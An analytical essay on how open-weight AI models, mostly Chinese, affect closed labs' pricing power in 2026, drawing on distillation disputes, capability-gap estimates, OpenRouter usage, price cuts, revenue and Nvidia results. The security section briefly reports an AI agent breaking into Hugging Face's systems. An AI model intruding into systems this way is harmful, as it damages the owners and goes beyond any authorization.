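Some of the open labs' progress comes from the closed labs' models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A lab can train on a stronger model's answers, use the stronger model to grade training examples the lab wrote itself, or discard its own model's attempts that the stronger model rates poorly.

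If followers need a leader to learn from, the leader may be able to slow them down by detecting and blocking the accounts they use. In the earlier example, each extra month of lead was worth $200 million.

How much this would achieve depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying US models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

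The evidence on K3 favours the smaller estimates of distillation's effect. One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but comes nowhere near explaining all of it. He also quotes a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech that it accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Lambert thinks its contribution was relatively small at most. Even Ball, who was at OpenAI by then and had an incentive to blame copying, wrote that it couldn't explain away K3's performance.

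Enforcement also has limits. Thompson calls stopping distillation nearly impossible, because it is done by sending questions to an API that the lab wants people to use. To prevent it completely, a lab would have to stop selling the model. He also quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who argue that the existing rules mostly hold back American open labs. Those labs obey the terms of service, so they have to rediscover what the closed labs know or learn it second-hand from Chinese models. A crackdown that slowed the Chinese labs would therefore slow the American open labs too. Advocates of open models also fear that treating distillation as theft could restrict models that labs developed independently, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

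### Security and the law

A buyer that can't use a Chinese model has one less alternative to a closed US model. In July 2026 Ball said that several US departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the law Congress had passed restricted only DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's models, and allowed waivers. According to an Axios report recounted by Mowshowitz, the administration had also considered tougher measures, including making US companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches, but officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped them.

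Dean Ball of OpenAI expected the government to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. If agencies issued enough warnings about possible backdoors, he thought, banks and other regulated firms would avoid the models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit OpenAI. Ball answered that he was making a prediction and didn't think "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" was a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

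In November the Republican chairs of two House committees went further and proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also recommended building up American open models, which would undo part of the restrictions' benefit to closed labs.

Such rules don't necessarily force buyers to use a closed model. A hospital that fears its records will reach China can run the Chinese model on its own machines or use an American host. If it worries about a flaw hidden in the weights, or a contract forbids Chinese models altogether, it can use an American open model instead. Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma are two such families, as the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* notes. The start-up Thinking Machines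 offers a third option, Inkling, which Lambert calls strong but not in the same class as K3.

The law firm's ceiling was $9 per million tokens, from an open price of $2 and a V of $7. Suppose the open model was Chinese and the firm's clients now forbid it. The best American open model costs $3 and makes more mistakes, so the closed model is worth $9 more than that one, and the ceiling rises to $12. The closed lab can charge up to $3 more because of the ban, but only until somebody in America releases an open model as good as the Chinese one.

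Trust can also count against closed models. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's defenders couldn't use American frontier models to investigate because the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The defenders instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 log entries, according to an account Thompson quotes, so V was negative for that job.

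### Ball's case against open models

Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, accepts that open models erode closed labs' margins and thinks this is bad. In a post on 17 July 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they eventually deter capital spending on AI. Lambert agrees, arguing that lower margins leave the labs less profit to put into the next model and that investors who expect smaller profits will put in less money. Ball feared this would lead to "full AI communism", with governments paying for frontier AI and providing it as a public service.

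Amodei argued that labs would spend every saving on smarter models, limited only by their financial resources. The weak point in this argument is that open models could reduce those resources.

When critics objected, Ball narrowed his claim to how fast the most capable models improve, and accepted that open models speed up adoption about as much as closed ones do, according to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to work on real problems is also a form of acceleration. He and Ball disagree about what to value, but his reply doesn't dispute Ball's claim about investment. Lambert also accepts the slowdown but welcomes it, because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves a few companies with less power. He doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and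 Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun asked whether the same logic would make free software such as Linux a form of dumping. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many companies share the cost of developing Linux, while a frontier model needs one very large payment before anybody can use it. Thompson's reply is stronger. He expects income from running models to grow much faster than the cost of training them, so labs could fund frontier models on thinner margins. If that's right, Ball's conclusion doesn't follow, even though his premise about margins is true.

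Ball's employer, OpenAI, didn't adopt his position. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI was a late signatory to an open letter defending open weights, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) warns that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models weakens competition.

If Ball is right about investment, the open labs would catch up with a frontier that had slowed down. They would then have to pay for the next advance themselves, from margins at least as thin as the closed labs'.

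## What prices, usage and revenue show

The two cases differ most on how long a closed lab stays ahead. In the earlier example, a model that cost $1 billion to train and earned $200 million a month needed a five-month lead to pay for itself. Estimates of that lead from 2026 range from about three to eight months, so whether the model makes money depends on which estimate is right.

### How long a lead lasts

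The best open models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time back to the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. This method favours open models, because it counts one as level if it beats the closed model in just 5% of statistical resamplings. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap did not steadily narrow after R1's release.

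The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer gap. In April it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

Tests that labs can't see in advance account for part of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, V4 Pro scored 74%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it settled on its list of tests before it had any results.

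Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about equal to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to match GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which gives a gap of 3.4 months. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide for a company with its own private code, because the company's work is more like PortBench than a public test.

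Kimi K3, released in July, has no overall rating from CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder reports that K3 ranked first for website code based on people's preferences, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test, where some American models came close to 90%. Mowshowitz estimates that K3 is at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

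The newest measurements are also of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap grew again.

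Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so their real technical lead may be longer than any of these figures. But released models are what matter for pricing, because customers can't buy the others. The lead also varies widely around the average, depending on the job. A company that builds websites might find closed models no better than K3 and have no reason to pay more for them, while a mathematician would find them far ahead.

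### Where buyers send their work

Much of the public data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. ITPro's *Cheap Chinese AI models could spell trouble for US big tech* cites a finding by the consultancy Juniper Research that the leading American providers' models handled 30% of the work on OpenRouter in 2026, down from 70% a year earlier. Chinese models had overtaken American ones by February, with 4.12 trillion tokens compared with 2.94 trillion. During one week in July, they accounted for 57% of the tokens used by US firms, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026).

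Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August were Chinese. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work.

OpenRouter's users aren't typical buyers. People use it because it makes switching between models easy, and developers can set one model as a fallback for another. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the heavy users in April 2025 included Chub AI, a site for role-play with chatbots, which used 17.4 billion tokens in a week. Programming has since grown to more than half of the traffic, so the users have probably become more like ordinary businesses. But the data still leaves out a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers. Leaving out direct purchases understates the use of closed models,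 and leaving out self-hosting understates the use of open ones.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, compared models' prices and use on the same marketplace with their test scores. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open ones on average. Many users stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the tests. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving this work to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and, across the whole market, saved customers about $25 billion in 2025.

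As with o1 and R1, these buyers either valued the closed model highly or hadn't got round to switching. The reversal on OpenRouter within about a year suggests that delay was a good part of the reason, at least among people who can switch easily. But CAISI's private tests support the first explanation too, since an open model that wins on public tests may still do worse on a buyer's own work.

Buyers look at more than price. *State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, plots each model's price against its use and finds an almost flat line. Expensive closed models get heavy use for valuable tasks, and cheap open ones get heavy use for routine work. The plot compares different models, so it doesn't show how many customers a lab would lose if it raised the price of one of them.

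Companies that switch often keep a closed model for the hardest part of the job. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, runs 1,400 agents on Z.ai's models but uses Anthropic's Fable to plan the work and OpenAI's Sol to review it. The legal software company Harvey trained GLM-5.2 further and lets it call Fable 5 when a task looks difficult. Cursor, a coding tool, put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with the work split between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own Composer model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi.

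Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Most of this use is routine. Airbnb told congressional investigators that Qwen helps with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. Alibaba therefore earns no revenue from Airbnb's use of Qwen, even if OpenAI or Anthropic has lost a sale.

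ChinaTechNews also cites an IDC survey of 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 staff. Of these, 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, but only one in five reported extensive use. Buying habits may hold some of the others back, because in July the big cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google still didn't offer the newest Chinese open models. A company that buys all its software through one of them would have had to find another supplier. Reputation matters too, and by November US officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

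### What happened to prices

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $0.87; from August, $1.98 or $3.96 depending on the hour |

The price of the best closed models fell little during eighteen months of free Chinese releases. OpenAI charged $60 for o1's output in January 2025, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable's in July 2026. Fable is far more capable, so buyers were getting much more for their money. The small fall in price fits Amodei's argument about a moving frontier.

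Open models haven't consistently become cheaper either. K3 costs more per token than the closed Sonnet 5. V4-Pro launched in April at $3.48, fell to $0.87, and since August has cost more than its launch price at busy times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing power. If losses explain part of the low prices, p may rise for future models.

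List prices are also a poor guide to what a job costs. In October *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) had AI agents build climate models and recorded the costs. The main run cost $43.69 with Kimi K3, $21.48 with GLM-5.2 and $7.67 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max cost $132.37, the most of any model billed by use, after reading more than six times as many tokens as V4 Pro.

CAISI made a similar comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model that scored about as well overall. At its launch price, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more per correct answer than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test, and was cheaper on five of the seven tests. So even before the August price cuts, OpenAI was charging roughly the same as the open model's price for this level of ability. It could charge a large premium only for models better than V4 Pro.

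By mid-August OpenAI had announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest and fastest current model, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price of Terra, a larger model, by 20%. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 and launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. That made Opus 5's output price $25, the same as Opus 4.8's, so Anthropic was in effect offering a better model at the old price.

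Falling costs can't explain all of this. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, an 80% drop would take about 14 months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only in April, so Luna was a few months old at most. Unless OpenAI found an unusually large saving, it was either giving up a wide margin or selling close to cost.

Rivalry among the American labs played a part in lowering prices. Pylon, a customer support company, estimates that one AI vendor has given it $1.6 million in free tokens this year, and two others gave it smaller amounts. "There's zero loyalty that I'm seeing," its chief executive said. List prices don't include these discounts, so the prices customers pay may have fallen further than the announced cuts suggest.

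But the pattern of OpenAI's cuts suggests that it was responding to the Chinese labs. It made the biggest cut to its cheapest model, Luna, which has the closest open alternatives, and a much smaller cut to the next model up. If OpenAI had been responding only to Anthropic, it would have had at least as much reason to cut the price of Sol, which competes directly with Fable. Google also sells cheap models and may have added to the pressure, but Chinese competition is still the most likely main cause of the cut to Luna. The case is weaker for Opus 5, which came out about a week after K3. Anthropic could have changed the price in that time, but it must have been building the model for months.

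### Revenue and the worth of a token share

A customer buys a billion output tokens a month from Fable at $50 per million, then moves 80% of them to V4-Pro at $0.87:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the closed lab | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Paid to DeepSeek | $0 | $696 |
| Closed lab's share of tokens | 100% | 20% |
| Closed lab's share of spending | 100% | about 93% |

The closed lab still gets nearly all the spending, but its income from this customer has fallen by 80%, from $50,000 to $10,000. The customer would have to use five times as many tokens, split the same way, to bring that income back to $50,000. If DeepSeek charges $3.96 instead, the closed lab's share of spending drops to about 76% while its income stays at $10,000. A lab can therefore keep a high share of spending, like the one American models have on OpenRouter, while losing a large part of its sales.

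Some customers have saved on this scale. Cursor's split job cost about 87% less than the version that used GPT-5.5 alone, and Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, said in June that it had halved its AI spending by moving staff towards Kimi and GLM.

Total revenue nevertheless kept growing. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. DeepSeek's revenue of $70.7 million for the first seven months comes to about $121 million a year, less than one eight-hundredth of the two American companies' total.

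The comparison with DeepSeek is less useful than it looks because an open model can take work from a closed lab without earning its maker anything, as Airbnb's use of Qwen shows. Growth at the American labs is better evidence. Up to July, new customers and new uses more than made up for any work that had moved to open models. But K3 came out in mid-July and OpenAI cut its prices afterwards, so Todd's figure can't show how either affected revenue.

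It doesn't show margins either, which matter more for pricing power. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares in July, and a prospectus has to include the cost of sales as well as revenue. A gross margin that held up after August would be strong evidence that the cuts reflected lower costs, while a sharp fall would mean customers had kept most of the benefit.

### Nvidia after the sell-off

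The investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 expected weaker demand for chips, and so far they have been badly wrong. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Net income was $65.3 billion. At that rate, about nine quarters of profit would equal the $589 billion in market value Nvidia lost in one day that January.

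Investors had a similar scare after Moonshot announced K3. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, and Apple briefly overtook it as the world's most valuable company. The November results cover the months just after that fall, but customers order chips well in advance, so those sales mostly reflect plans made before K3.

Data centres brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, or roughly $108 billion. That is more than the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at July's rate. Much of it came from cloud companies that are building ahead of demand. ITPro reports that the four largest are expected to make $725 billion in capital investments in 2026, up 77% on the year before. Because the chips can run both open and closed models, Nvidia's sales, like the sell-off, are weak evidence of the closed labs' pricing power.
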